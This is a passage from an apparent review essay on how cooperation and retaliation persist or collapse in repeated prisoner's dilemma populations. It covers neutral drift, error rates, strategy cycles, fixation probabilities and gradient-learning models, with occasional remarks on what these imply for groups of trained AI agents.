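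Mistakes also weaken uncooperative equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, proved that when mistakes are very rare and players very patient, stable play in the prisoner's dilemma must be almost fully cooperative, and that a stable strategy of this kind exists. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, illustrates the argument with a population of residents who alternate between cooperating and defecting, and defect forever once anyone breaks the pattern. No mutant does better than the residents if nobody makes mistakes. But when a mistake breaks the pattern, a mutant can cooperate once as a signal, continue if its partner responds, and otherwise defect as the residents do. Such mutants lose almost nothing against residents and do much better with one another.

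The protection that mistakes provide depends on how often they happen. Suppose 1% of moves in the running example are accidental defections, and an ALLC mutant appears among contrite TFT players. Each time its partner defects by accident, ALLC earns 3 in the next round, where a contrite player would have earned 4. This lowers its average payoff by about 0.009 per round, or 0.3%. With 20 agents, its chance of reaching 63% of the population barely falls, from 7.7% to 7.6%. With 1,000 agents, the chance falls by two thirds, to about 0.05%, and with 10,000 it is practically zero.

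But a mutant can keep the response to occasional mistakes and lose the more important response to persistent defection. Consider an agent that answers a single defection correctly but cooperates permanently if its partner then defects again. Even with a 1% error rate, two accidental defections in a row by the same partner start in only about one round in 10,000, so this agent is nearly neutral. ALLD would earn 3.73 per round against it. Selection maintains retaliation against persistent defectors only if agents meet persistent defection, or something close to it, often enough to affect their payoffs.

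Nearly neutral variants also accumulated in Boerlijst and colleagues' simulations, but cooperation lasted. Of 100 runs that started from ALLD, with T = 5.5 and an error rate of 0.1%, 68 ended in mixtures of strategies that resembled contrite TFT, only 11 in contrite TFT alone, and 21 in a related error-correcting strategy or mixtures close to it. This is some evidence that mistakes help sustain cooperation. However, the strategies could respond only to the last round and the players' standing, and the simulation left out the drift of a finite population because it updated population shares by a formula with no random sampling.

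The type of mistake also matters. If a contrite player wrongly believes that its partner has defected, the two fall into alternating defections and average 2 per round, whereas win-stay, lose-shift recovers. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes a related problem in agents that infer each other's intentions. One agent may retaliate against an accidental defection, and its partner then correctly reads the retaliation as hostile, which can leave the pair in lasting hostility. The same kind of noise caused only temporary disruption against a fixed TFT player. Errors can therefore keep retaliation in use while also reducing the payoffs of agents that retaliate.

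### When retaliation has a cost

A second objection to the drift argument is that exact ties are unrealistic, because a more complicated strategy probably takes some resources to run. But even a tiny payoff penalty for complexity would break the tie between TFT and ALLC in ALLC's favor. As an automaton, TFT needs two states and ALLC needs one, so with any penalty per state ALLC earns slightly more and spreads by selection. In the example with 1% errors, a penalty of 0.009 per round for the ability to retaliate would cancel the whole advantage of having it.

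Binmore and Samuelson (1992) nevertheless found, as van Veelen and García explain, that a stable strategy in endless games must cooperate with itself after an initial phase. Binmore and Samuelson's definition of stability puts payoffs first and uses simplicity only to break ties. A stable strategy can keep its ability to punish because it also passes through the states it needs for punishment at the start of every match, so it has no unused parts.

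A two-state strategy shows how this works when δ is below 1. It defects in the first round, then cooperates for as long as its partner does, and starts over if the partner defects. At δ = 0.9, two such players earn 2.8 per round and ALLD earns 2.42 against them, so the strategy is an equilibrium if the cost of complexity is small enough. Deleting the defecting state would change play in every match, which prevents a simpler mutant from spreading by neutral drift.

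Van Veelen and García reply that a mutant need not be simpler than the original strategy. It can keep both states and change only the transition, so that it defects once and then cooperates whatever happens. It has the same running cost and earns the same as the original, but ALLD earns 3.7 against it. With positive costs, they find that ALLD is evolutionarily stable and that no strategy with any cooperation is robust against indirect invasions. In their simulations, average cooperation rose as the cost fell towards zero. When costs are very small, the dynamics resemble those of the cost-free game, because nearly neutral mutants still drift, including those that lead away from ALLD.

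### Limited sets of strategies

The theorem allows any mutant, but real agents may vary only in certain ways. If TFT and ALLD were the only possible strategies, neutral drift could not remove retaliation. García and van Veelen argue that the instability does not depend on unusual or clever strategies. Finite automata can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as one likes, and strategies that need more powerful machines are unstable in the same ways. The paper concludes that how agents explore new strategies matters more for cooperation than how sophisticated the strategies are.

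This reply is convincing for TFT, since adding ALLC to the list of strategies is enough to make the decline possible, and ALLC is about as simple as a strategy can be. It is weaker as a prediction about a particular group of AI agents. If an operator runs identical copies of one frozen model, there are no variants, so drift cannot occur. Drift requires something that makes the agents differ, such as separate further training for each copy, and some of those differences must change how agents respond to defection without changing how they behave among cooperators.

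### Do trained networks lose retaliation they don't use?

Drift in a population replaces agents that retaliate with agents that do not. A single agent that keeps training would have to lose the ability itself, and whether it does depends partly on how it stores what it has learned. A learner with a separate table entry for each situation updates an entry only when that situation arises, so its response to defection would stay intact if its partners never defected. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training it on cooperative matches could change its response to defection even though that response had no effect on reward.

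Networks sometimes lose skills in this way, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-play, in which an agent trains against versions of itself, as notorious for producing agents that forget how to beat earlier opponents. The usual remedy is to keep sampling those opponents during training. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), controllers trained against an adversary at some stages forgot how to operate without one. But *ASH* (2026) reports that the final version of an agent trained on the video game Pokémon Emerald could still play from the beginning, and passed the early milestones faster than it had while learning. None of these experiments involved retaliation in a social dilemma.

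The closest test on trained agents comes from simulated markets. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers trained by Q-learning. Each seller kept a table of the estimated value of each price after each pair of previous prices. The sellers learned to charge well above the competitive price, which is cooperation between them at their customers' expense. Random experimentation faded out during training, so deviations became rare. The researchers then stopped the agents' learning and forced one seller in each pair to undercut the other for one period. The other seller's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in nearly all pairs both prices later recovered. Earlier researchers had interpreted this pattern as punishment that deters undercutting.

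The price drop after an undercut was a poor deterrent. A forced price increase, which helps the other seller, produced the same kind of drop in 960 pairs. The single undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best deviation the researchers could compute against each frozen partner raised profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by deviating. High prices lasted because neither seller tried the profitable deviation. The tables could have held an effective punishment rule, since the researchers built such rules by hand and the tables represented them exactly.

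Trained agents can therefore keep cooperating without a response that would protect them from a capable exploiter. The experiment does not show that they once had such a response and lost it, and because its agents used tables, it provides little evidence about side effects in networks. In a separate experiment by Weis and colleagues, sequence models learned to cooperate when training included a varied pool of fixed strategies, but fell into mutual defection when they trained only against another learner. The models that defected had failed to establish cooperation, so this result does not show cooperating agents gradually losing the ability to retaliate.

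The claim that continued training among cooperators gradually reduces a network's ability to retaliate is an inference from evolutionary theory and from forgetting in other tasks. A direct test would take a network that retaliates, train it further with only cooperative partners, and force a partner to defect at regular intervals to see whether the retaliation weakens. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) forced a language-model agent's opponent into a more aggressive choice, but without any further training. The agent retaliated in the same round and cooperated again in the next, once the opponent had backed down.

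## Population cycles and how long cooperation lasts

A population can cycle through invasion and neutral drift. When everyone plays ALLD, a few TFT players may get past their early disadvantage by luck and then take over. ALLC then spreads among them by neutral drift. Once ALLC is common enough (about 63% in the running example), defectors spread again and the population returns to ALLD. Because no stage lasts forever, the useful measure is the share of time the population cooperates.

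*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studied this loop in finite populations with only three strategies: ALLC, ALLD and TFT. Each strategy occasionally mutated into either of the others with equal probability. TFT's payoff was reduced slightly because it is more complicated, so selection as well as chance helped ALLC replace it. The population cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back, and under some conditions it spent almost all its time at TFT. One would have expected it to settle at ALLD, which was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any mutant playing against ALLD earned strictly less than ALLD did against itself.

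The two facts are compatible because a strict equilibrium guarantees only that the first mutant is at a disadvantage. The time a population spends at an equilibrium depends on how often mutants overcome that disadvantage and how quickly the population leaves the other states.

### The share of time at each strategy

If mutations are rare enough, each mutant's descendants either die out or take over before the next mutant appears. The population then almost always consists of a single strategy and occasionally jumps from one strategy to another. *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) uses this simplification to calculate the share of time the population spends at each strategy in the long run. The calculation requires only the fixation probabilities, which are the chances that a single mutant with one strategy takes over a population using another.

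The running example uses García and Traulsen's settings: 20 agents, δ = 0.9, no cost for TFT, and a fitness of exp(payoff). An agent that earns 1 more per round than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to produce a copy. The fixation formula gives the following chances that a single mutant takes over.

| | ALLC mutant | ALLD mutant | TFT mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| among ALLC | – | 0.686 | 0.050 |
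| among ALLD | almost 0 | – | 0.142 |
| among TFT | 0.050 | 0.0000001 | – |

In the long run the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. If each kind of mutant is equally common, and C, D and T are the shares of time spent at ALLC, ALLD and TFT, this requires

0.050 T = (0.686 + 0.050) C

0.142 D = 0.686 C.

The first equation balances arrivals at ALLC, which come from TFT, against departures to ALLD and TFT. The second does the same for ALLD. Together with the condition that the shares add up to 1, these equations imply that the population spends 71.6% of its time at TFT, 23.6% at ALLD and 4.9% at ALLC. It cooperates about 76% of the time.

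TFT has the largest share because the population is slow to leave it. On average, 40 mutants with a different strategy appear before one of them replaces TFT, compared with 14 for ALLD and fewer than 3 for ALLC. A full loop takes about 60 mutants. If one birth in 1,000 produces a mutant with a strategy picked at random from the three, the loop takes about 90,000 births, or 4,500 generations. A short trial could easily miss the end of a cooperative period. If an experimenter introduced ten mutants into a TFT population one after another, TFT would still be in place at the end of 78% of trials, although it is certain to be replaced eventually.

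Subtracting 0.01 from TFT's payoff each round reduces its share of the time only to 69%. Subtracting 0.1 reduces it to 45% and makes ALLD the most common strategy, at 48%. The lower payoff makes it easier for ALLC to replace TFT and harder for TFT to replace ALLD.

### Population size and the length of the game

The same calculation gives TFT very different shares of the time in larger populations, depending on how long the game lasts.

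| Agents | TFT's share, 10 rounds expected | TFT's share, game with no end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 77% |
| 100 | 82% | 90% |
| 500 | 74% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 8% | 98% |

A larger population makes TFT harder to replace with ALLC, but also makes ALLD harder to replace with TFT. A neutral ALLC mutant takes over a TFT population with probability 1/N, which falls as the population grows. TFT needs a 5.6% share before it outearns ALLD, which is three players in a population of 20 but 57 in a population of 1,000. In the larger population, a single TFT mutant's chance of taking over drops to about 0.1%, the same as a neutral mutant's. Populations this large or larger spend most of their time defecting.

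In a game with no end, TFT faces no such barrier. As the population size N grows, TFT's chance of replacing ALLD shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, while ALLC's chance of replacing TFT shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N. The share of time the population spends playing TFT therefore approaches 100%.

Fudenberg and Imhof proved similar results for a broad class of imitation processes, with win-stay, lose-shift added as a fourth strategy. For any fixed number of rounds, the share of time the population spends playing ALLD approaches 100% as the population grows without limit. But if the population is neither too small nor too large and the game is long enough, conditional cooperators dominate. When 2R > T + P, as in the running example (6 > 5), the population then spends about two thirds of its time playing TFT and about one third playing win-stay, lose-shift.

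The two-to-one ratio follows from where each population can drift. A TFT population can drift to win-stay, lose-shift or to ALLC. If it drifts to ALLC, defectors soon take over, and TFT then replaces them. A win-stay, lose-shift population can drift to TFT directly or to ALLC, which leads to TFT in the same way. The population therefore moves from win-stay, lose-shift to TFT twice as often as it moves back.

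Large populations can favour either cooperation or defection, depending on the length of the game. The size of a group of AI agents would therefore be little help in predicting how stable their cooperation is, unless we also knew the expected number of rounds that the same two agents play together.

### When mutants arrive more often

All these figures assume that each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. With 20 agents, a neutral mutant that takes over does so after 380 births on average. At one mutation per 1,000 births, a mutant with a different strategy appears about once every 1,500 births, so the assumption roughly holds. At one per 100 births, such a mutant appears about every 150 births, and takeovers overlap. With 1,000 agents, a neutral takeover needs about a million births, so the table's figures for that size apply only if mutations are extremely rare.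 Fudenberg and Imhof therefore let the mutation rate shrink to zero before letting the population grow, and they warn that the order matters.

Faster mutation keeps several strategies in the population at once. Defectors can then spread before ALLC has completely replaced TFT, which shortens cooperative periods. But several TFT mutants may also appear among defectors at the same time, which shortens periods of defection. The net effect at moderate mutation rates isn't obvious from the rare-mutation calculation. At the highest rate, every newborn gets a random strategy, so each of the three strategies makes up a third of the population on average. About 57% of moves are cooperative in that case, compared with 76% when mutations are rare.

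Mutation alone can keep the loop going in an infinitely large population, where chance plays no part. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, added mutation to the replicator equation for the same three strategies, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and a game with no end. Without mutation, the population almost always ended as a mixture of TFT and ALLC if TFT had no cost, but ALLD took over if TFT had any cost, however small.

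Mutation changed this outcome for some combinations of cost and mutation rate. When TFT sometimes mutated into ALLC, for example, the population could settle into a regular cycle through all three strategies or into a steady mixture with substantial cooperation. Even then, a population that started close enough to ALLD stayed there. Toupo and colleagues found cycles through all three strategies no matter which single strategy mutated into which other, and the cycles always ran from ALLD towards TFT, then ALLC, then back to ALLD.

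### How the choice of strategies changes the answer

García and Traulsen object that this model gives cooperation an unfair advantage. Two of its three strategies cooperate with their own kind, so a population would cooperate two thirds of the time even if payoffs had no effect on who gets copied. TFT looks at its partner's last move, so they think a fair test should include every strategy that looks at no more than that. There are eight, since a strategy may open with either move and respond to cooperation and to defection with either move.

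García and Traulsen compared the sets and found that the three-strategy model overstates cooperation modestly but noticeably. In the running example, repeating the rare-mutation calculation with all eight strategies lowers cooperation from 76% to about 71%. The population still spends 67% of its time at TFT and 19% at ALLD, but it spends 10% at a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects. That strategy does well because it earns 3.9 against ALLC, almost as much as ALLD does, and loses little against other defectors. A modeller would probably leave it out as pointless.

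Using eight strategies instead of three lowers the level of cooperation but strengthens the case that reciprocity causes it. Without selection, a population with the eight strategies would cooperate exactly half the time, so selection adds about 21 percentage points, compared with about 10 with three strategies.

Other models are more sensitive to the choice. García and Traulsen discuss a group game in which agents may contribute to a common pool, contribute and also punish those who don't, contribute nothing, or stay out. The population cycles among these four strategies but spends most of its time with contributors who punish. If every agent can punish any other, including those who stay out, there are 24 strategies and cooperation collapses. It recovers if agents who stay out can neither punish nor be punished.

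In another example, agents use reputations to decide whom to help. Cooperation is common when a fixed rule assigns reputations and agents choose only how to respond to them. When each agent also has its own rule for judging others, the number of strategies rises from 4 to 64 and cooperation collapses. Agents with different rules may behave identically and earn the same, so the rules drift, much as unconditional cooperators (ALLC) drift into a tit-for-tat (TFT) population.

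These examples make it risky to apply a model's time share to real agents. The 76% figure depends on which mutants can appear, and García and Traulsen think it unlikely that companies will disclose enough about their agents for anyone to list the possible deviations. The loop is better established than the numbers, since Baek and colleagues describe the same sequence in a model with four strategies, 100 agents and occasional mistakes. In their model, the mistakes give ALLC an advantage over TFT. The fourth strategy, anti-tit-for-tat, cooperates only after its partner has defected, and like ALLD it can replace ALLC.

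### Cycles without a collapse

Strategies can also keep replacing one another while behaviour hardly changes. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) modelled agents that learn which of 100 strategies to use in a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Four of the strategies were close to ALLC, ALLD, TFT and anti-tit-for-tat, with a 1% chance of departing from the rule at each move, and the other 96 were random. Each agent had a probability of choosing each strategy, and these probabilities changed according to a formula with the same form as the replicator equation.

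The agents started with equal probabilities for all strategies. They moved first to ALLD, then to TFT, and then to a generous version of TFT (GTFT) that forgives 24% of defections. After that they cycled indefinitely among GTFT, ALLC and anti-tit-for-tat. During the cycle, cooperation stayed close to 100% and the average payoff close to that of full cooperation.

The payoffs among these three strategies explain why the cycle does so little damage. ALLC spreads among GTFT players because it never responds to accidental defections. Anti-tit-for-tat then spreads because it earns 4.93 per round against ALLC, more than the 3.96 that ALLC players earn from one another. But it earns only 2.40 against GTFT, less than the 3.84 that GTFT players earn from one another, so it declines as GTFT recovers.

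Under the replicator equation, each strategy's average share over a repeating cycle equals its share at the point where all the strategies earn the same payoff. For these three strategies, the average shares are about 40% GTFT, 59% ALLC and 1% anti-tit-for-tat, and the population earns 97% of the payoff from full cooperation. ALLD would average 3.46 against this population, which itself averages 3.89, so ALLD cannot return, even though it would beat a population of ALLC alone.

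The two loops differ in whether retaliation disappears. In the first loop, through ALLD, ALLC replaces TFT completely, leaving no retaliators to stop the defectors. In the cycle that Geng and colleagues found, GTFT never disappears. When nearly everyone plays ALLC, GTFT earns slightly more than ALLC (3.97 against 3.96) because it saves the cost of cooperating after some of its partners' mistakes.

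That advantage is less than 0.01 per round, which would give little protection in a small population. The learning formula also leaves out chance, so no strategy can die out. If random events could remove GTFT while ALLC was common, defectors might return, as they do in the finite populations that Imhof and colleagues studied. The result shows that strategies can replace one another without reducing cooperation, but it is weak evidence that cooperation would last in a small group of agents.

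Geng and colleagues also studied Q-learning agents that choose individual moves. In a repeated donation game with the same payoffs, agents that started from ALLD moved to win-stay, lose-shift. This strategy is stable if the agents' discount factor, the weight they give to the next round relative to the current one, exceeds c/(b − c), which is one quarter here. TFT is not stable for these agents, because an agent whose partner plays TFT does better by switching to ALLC, or to ALLD if its discount factor is too low.

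Chance enters here through the batches of experience from which the agents learn. Each update uses a sample of B moves, and a small sample can mislead a learner about which action pays more. To see how often such errors would move agents between cooperation and defection, Geng and colleagues analysed a one-shot stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is the best reply to cooperation and defection the best reply to defection. With learning rate α and very little random exploration, the rates of switching are roughly

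cooperation to defection: exp[−B(R − T)² / (α(T − P)²)]

defection to cooperation: exp[−B(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²)].

With R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the exponent is −4B/α for leaving cooperation and −B/(16α) for leaving defection, so the learners leave defection far more readily. Larger batches make both switches rarer, just as larger populations make takeovers rarer in the evolutionary model. With large batches, a group that starts out defecting may therefore keep defecting for a very long time, even though it would eventually spend most of its time cooperating.

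## What self-interested gradient learning does to reciprocity and forgiveness

A gradient learner changes its own strategy, so it could start out cooperative and learn to defect. Selection, by contrast, can remove cooperation only by replacing agents.

Wolfe and Plotkin studied populations of gradient learners playing an infinitely repeated donation game. Each agent's strategy again consists of two probabilities of cooperating, called reciprocity (p, after the partner cooperates) and forgiveness (q, after the partner defects). The degree of reciprocity is r = p − q, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for always cooperating or always defecting. Both p and q stay between 0.001 and 0.999, which is equivalent to a small error rate. At each learning step, every agent plays every other agent, and then all agents update their strategies simultaneously.

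### When it pays to cooperate more

Suppose agent 1 cooperates in a share x₁ of rounds and agent 2 in a share x₂. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection, and its probability is higher by r₂ after a cooperation, so

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.

Agent 1's payoff per round is bx₂ − cx₁. If it cooperates slightly more often, each additional act costs it c and raises its partner's cooperation by r₂, which is worth br₂. Cooperating more therefore pays only if

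r₂ > c/b.

The condition depends on the partner's strategy, not the learner's own. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, the values in Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulations, the threshold is 1/2. An additional act of cooperation reduces the learner's payoff by 0.5 and brings back 1 from a TFT partner, 0.3 from a partner with r = 0.3, and nothing from an ALLC partner. A self-interested learner whose partners all play ALLC will therefore learn to defect. In an infinitely repeated game, the same threshold determines whether ALLD can invade a population of forgiving cooperators.

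The condition gives the direction of learning. The gradient gives the speed, which differs between the two probabilities:

- for p: (br₂ − c) x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)
- for q: (br₂ − c)(1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂).

Reciprocity matters only after the partner has cooperated, so its gradient is proportional to how often the partner cooperates. Forgiveness matters only after the partner has defected. A learner surrounded by agents that nearly always defect therefore loses its forgiveness quickly but keeps almost all of its reciprocity.

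In a population of identical agents with the same learning rate, every partner's r equals the learner's own. Suppose all agents start with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. They cooperate in half of all rounds, and their r is 0.8, well above 1/2, so both probabilities rise. With a learning rate of 0.2, reciprocity reaches its maximum after two steps, and forgiveness then rises slowly towards one half. If the agents instead start with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, they cooperate in 83% of rounds, but their r is only 0.4, so both probabilities fall and the population ends at ALLD.

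The population that cooperates more at the start loses its cooperation. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) reports the same pattern in pairs of gradient learners. Two learners that both start at unconditional cooperation (ALLC) learn to defect, while two that start at tit-for-tat (TFT) go on cooperating. If agents will keep learning from their own rewards, their cooperation rate at the end of training is a poor predictor of whether they will keep cooperating. Developers would need to measure how much less the agents cooperate after a defection.

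### How forgiveness collapses

In Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulation, 2,500 agents started with values of p and q drawn at random from the whole range. In one version, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, and the population ended at ALLD, with payoffs near zero. In the other, learning rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, which gives the same average. That population ended close to a form of GTFT that forgives about half of all defections, with payoffs close to those of full cooperation.

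Both populations lost their forgiveness first. The average degree of reciprocity among random strategies is zero, so at the start every agent gains by lowering both p and q. As they do, defection becomes common, and the gradient then acts almost entirely on forgiveness. In a population of only ALLD, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity. A learner that still had q = 0.8 at that point would lose all its forgiveness while its reciprocity fell by only about 0.001.

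Slow learners benefit from this timing because they change very little during the early steps, when learning reduces both probabilities, and mostly change later, when it reduces only forgiveness. Some therefore reach the minimum of q with a high p. Fast learners have lost much of their reciprocity by then. When all agents learn at the same rate, no agent is slow enough to keep a very high p.

In the long stage that follows, all agents have almost no forgiveness and only their reciprocity can change, which it does slowly because cooperation is rare. The varied population entered this stage with more agents at ALLD and a lower average reciprocity than the equal-rate population, but its most reciprocal agents were more reciprocal than those in the equal-rate population.

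Those few agents matter because the gradient gives much more weight to partners with a high r if the learner's own r is also high. Two such agents return each other's cooperation many times. When b = 1 and c = 1/2, the upward push that a learner with r = 0.9 gets from one partner with r = 0.9 outweighs the downward push from about 42 defectors. If both have r = 0.6, the upward push doesn't outweigh the downward push from even one defector. A small group of strong reciprocators can therefore survive among defectors, even though a larger group of moderate ones may not.

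In the varied population, agents near TFT accumulated. Around step 4,600 they began to forgive, because their partners now had an r above the threshold, and the defectors followed. By step 5,800 every agent had maximum reciprocity, and average forgiveness was 0.41. In the equal-rate population, reciprocity gradually disappeared.

Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates once the wait had begun, and the results confirmed that the wait is the turning point. The population with varied rates still reached GTFT when they switched it to equal rates, provided those rates were low enough. The equal-rate population still went to ALLD when they switched it to varied rates. Varied rates therefore work by preserving reciprocity during the collapse and cannot create it afterwards.

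Wolfe and Plotkin also ran 25 starting populations for each combination of population size, benefit-to-cost ratio and spread of learning rates. With 1,000 agents, nearly all runs of a given combination ended the same way, and a wider spread of learning rates allowed cooperation at some benefit-to-cost ratios where a narrower spread did not. At some low ratios, none of the spreads tested led to cooperation. With 10 agents, the outcomes were mixed, so the result is weaker evidence about small groups.

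### What the theorems cover

Two theorems support parts of this account. One concerns the wait, when nobody forgives. Each partner pushes a learner's reciprocity up if the partner's r is above c/b, and down if it is below. Wolfe and Plotkin add up these pushes, giving every upward push the largest value it could have for any learner. If the total is still negative, the whole population reaches ALLD in a finite number of steps, whatever the learning rates. The theorem also shows that if even an agent at ALLD would gain from more reciprocity, so would everyone else, and the population reaches TFT.

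The cooperative half unrealistically assumes that forgiveness stays at its minimum, because agents start to forgive once their partners reciprocate enough. Neither simulated population met either condition when the wait began. The equal-rate population met the condition for ALLD by step 1,900, which makes its final collapse certain. The varied population started forgiving before it met the condition for TFT, so the evidence that it reaches cooperation comes from simulation.

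The other theorem concerns populations in which everyone has the maximum reciprocity. In such a population, the gradient of an agent's payoff with respect to its own forgiveness is zero for every agent if and only if they all have q = 1 − c/b, less the error rate. This is the GTFT of the simulations, with q = 0.499. If the agents differed in forgiveness, the less forgiving ones would give more weight to their most reciprocal partners, so the gradient could not be zero for all of them. The theorem identifies a resting point but doesn't show that a population will reach it or return to it after a disturbance.

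### Why generous tit-for-tat is a fragile resting point

At this level of forgiveness, r equals c/b. Any additional cooperation costs a partner c and brings back c, so the partner earns the same whatever it does. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, ALLC, ALLD and GTFT all earn about 0.5 per round against GTFT. Learning stops because no agent can earn more by changing its strategy, but there is also no loss to deter it from changing.

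If all agents become slightly more forgiving, r drops below c/b, and every agent gains by lowering both p and q. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population in which all agents undergo the same shift and share the same learning rate never returns, provided the rate is not too high (0.2 is low enough here). Forgiveness may fall faster than reciprocity, which raises r towards the threshold, but each step covers only part of the remaining distance, so r never crosses it. In a simulation, an increase in forgiveness of one millionth was enough to start the decline.

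Their closest test of whether established cooperation survives further learning used less uniform disturbances. They started 250 agents at GTFT and shifted the strategies of a random share of them, from 1% to all, by up to 0.01 in random directions. They ran 500 simulations with equal learning rates and 500 with varied rates. Every agent regained maximum reciprocity in every run with varied rates, while none ever did with equal rates. The varied-rate populations first moved away from GTFT, while slow learners kept their reciprocity, and then returned with shrinking oscillations.

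The population in the main simulation also approached GTFT slowly and unevenly. Once average forgiveness neared one half, several very forgiving agents began to defect more after their partners had cooperated. The others responded by forgiving less, and most of these exploiters returned to full reciprocity. After 25,000 steps, one agent still had a reciprocity of only 0.68. In a smaller version of the population, with learning rates 100 times as high, that agent returned to nearly full reciprocity within 10 billion further updates.

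These results are relevant to agents that training has made strongly reciprocal. The identical agents that started with r = 0.8 kept cooperating, but self-interested learning made them more forgiving until they had no protection left. With the running example's cost-to-benefit ratio of one third, their forgiveness would settle at two thirds. Stewart and Plotkin's condition for robustness against every possible mutant allowed forgiveness of only 28% in a population of 100.

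Such a population would be in trouble if an operator also copied agents according to their earnings. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, one ALLD agent among GTFT agents earns 0.5 per round. The GTFT agents earn 0.5 from one another but lose 0.25 per round when they meet the defector, so on average they earn less than it does. Defection would spread. Learning and selection can therefore be more damaging together than either would be alone, since learning removes the protection that selection then tests. (Whether selection also changes the learning rules themselves is a separate question.)

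### Noise and changing partners

Adding noise to learning is another remedy, besides varying the learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to every update, a population with equal learning rates also settled near GTFT. Noise keeps strategies from becoming too similar, so some agents are likely to have high reciprocity when others need reciprocal partners to learn from.

It did not help isolated pairs. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 1,000 pairs of noisy learners that played only each other. By step 1,240, 98.9% of the pairs had fallen below 5% cooperation, and the remaining 1.1% cooperated almost fully. A pair has no third agent to preserve reciprocity, so once both partners have lost it, neither has a reason to cooperate.

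McAvoy and colleagues also found that a population can learn to cooperate when fixed pairs mostly fail to, but their agents all had the same learning rate and their updates had no added noise. The strategies could respond to both players' last moves. The 1,000 agents either stayed in the same 500 pairs throughout or changed partners at random before every learning step. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the fixed pairs ended with an average payoff just above 1, because only a few had learned to cooperate. The re-paired population first declined in the same way but then recovered until its average payoff was 3.

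The recovery resembles the one in Wolfe and Plotkin's varied population. In a simplified version with only p and q, most agents first moved towards ALLD, but some stayed near TFT. Once defection was common, the agents near TFT gained by cooperating and forgiving more. Defectors that met them then gained by cooperating.

Equal learning rates did not prevent cooperation here, which is harder to explain. An agent that learns from one random partner at a time gets a noisy estimate of its gradient against the whole population, which might have the same effect as added noise. But McAvoy and colleagues also solved equations for an infinitely large population, where chance plays no part, and cooperation recovered there too. The two studies used different payoffs and different ways of keeping probabilities within their limits, and either difference could matter. McAvoy and colleagues applied the limits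 after each encounter, while Wolfe and Plotkin first averaged over all partners. The finding that equal rates lead to defection may therefore depend on details of the model. But both studies found that self-interested gradient learning usually destroys cooperation in isolated pairs that start with random strategies.

McAvoy and colleagues note that if all agents start at ALLD (always defect), changing partners will never move them away from it, because there is no reciprocity to learn from.

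### Strategies that p and q cannot describe

A strategy with only two probabilities ignores the agent's own last move. This rules out win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players made the same move, and grim trigger, which here means cooperating only after both players cooperated. It also rules out strategies that depend on earlier rounds.

LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, studied the larger set of strategies that have a separate probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. They followed populations of identical agents that move up the payoff gradient, with a cost-to-benefit ratio of only 0.1. Of 6,561 evenly spaced starting points, 28% led to full cooperation and 21% to full defection. Another 6% led to strategies that fix the partner's payoff, as GTFT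 does in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. The rest stopped at other strategies, where one of the four probabilities had reached 0 or 1 and the calculation ended.

When strategies take account of both players' moves, the rate of cooperation can also change direction during learning. LaPorte and colleagues found cases where it rose, fell and rose again to full cooperation, and one where it oscillated and settled at an intermediate level. In a population of identical agents with only p and q, the rate either rises throughout or falls throughout.

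Pairs of learners can do much better with these strategies, at least under a different learning method. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studied two agents that estimate the long-run value of each move given the outcome of the last round. The agents usually choose the move with the higher estimate but occasionally choose at random. Only ALLD, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift can be stable under this process, and only win-stay-lose-shift sustains cooperation despite the random moves.

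Barfuss and Meylahn isolated the effect of chance on learning. When each update used exact averages, at most 40–50% of random starting values led to win-stay, lose-shift. When the agents learned from batches of a few thousand rounds, the share rose above 80%. The shares of ALLD and grim trigger first grew and then shrank. From this, they hypothesize that sampling errors dislodge learners from those two strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift.

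This seems to conflict with the failure of Wolfe and Plotkin's noisy pairs, but those pairs could not play win-stay, lose-shift, and they followed a payoff gradient instead of estimating the value of each move. Nobody has compared the methods on the same set of strategies, so it is unclear which difference matters more. Noise was not enough for Barfuss and Meylahn's learners either. Cooperation stayed low when they explored randomly at a rate of 0.3. Too little exploration slowed learning, and agents that updated after every round needed around a million rounds to reach high cooperation.

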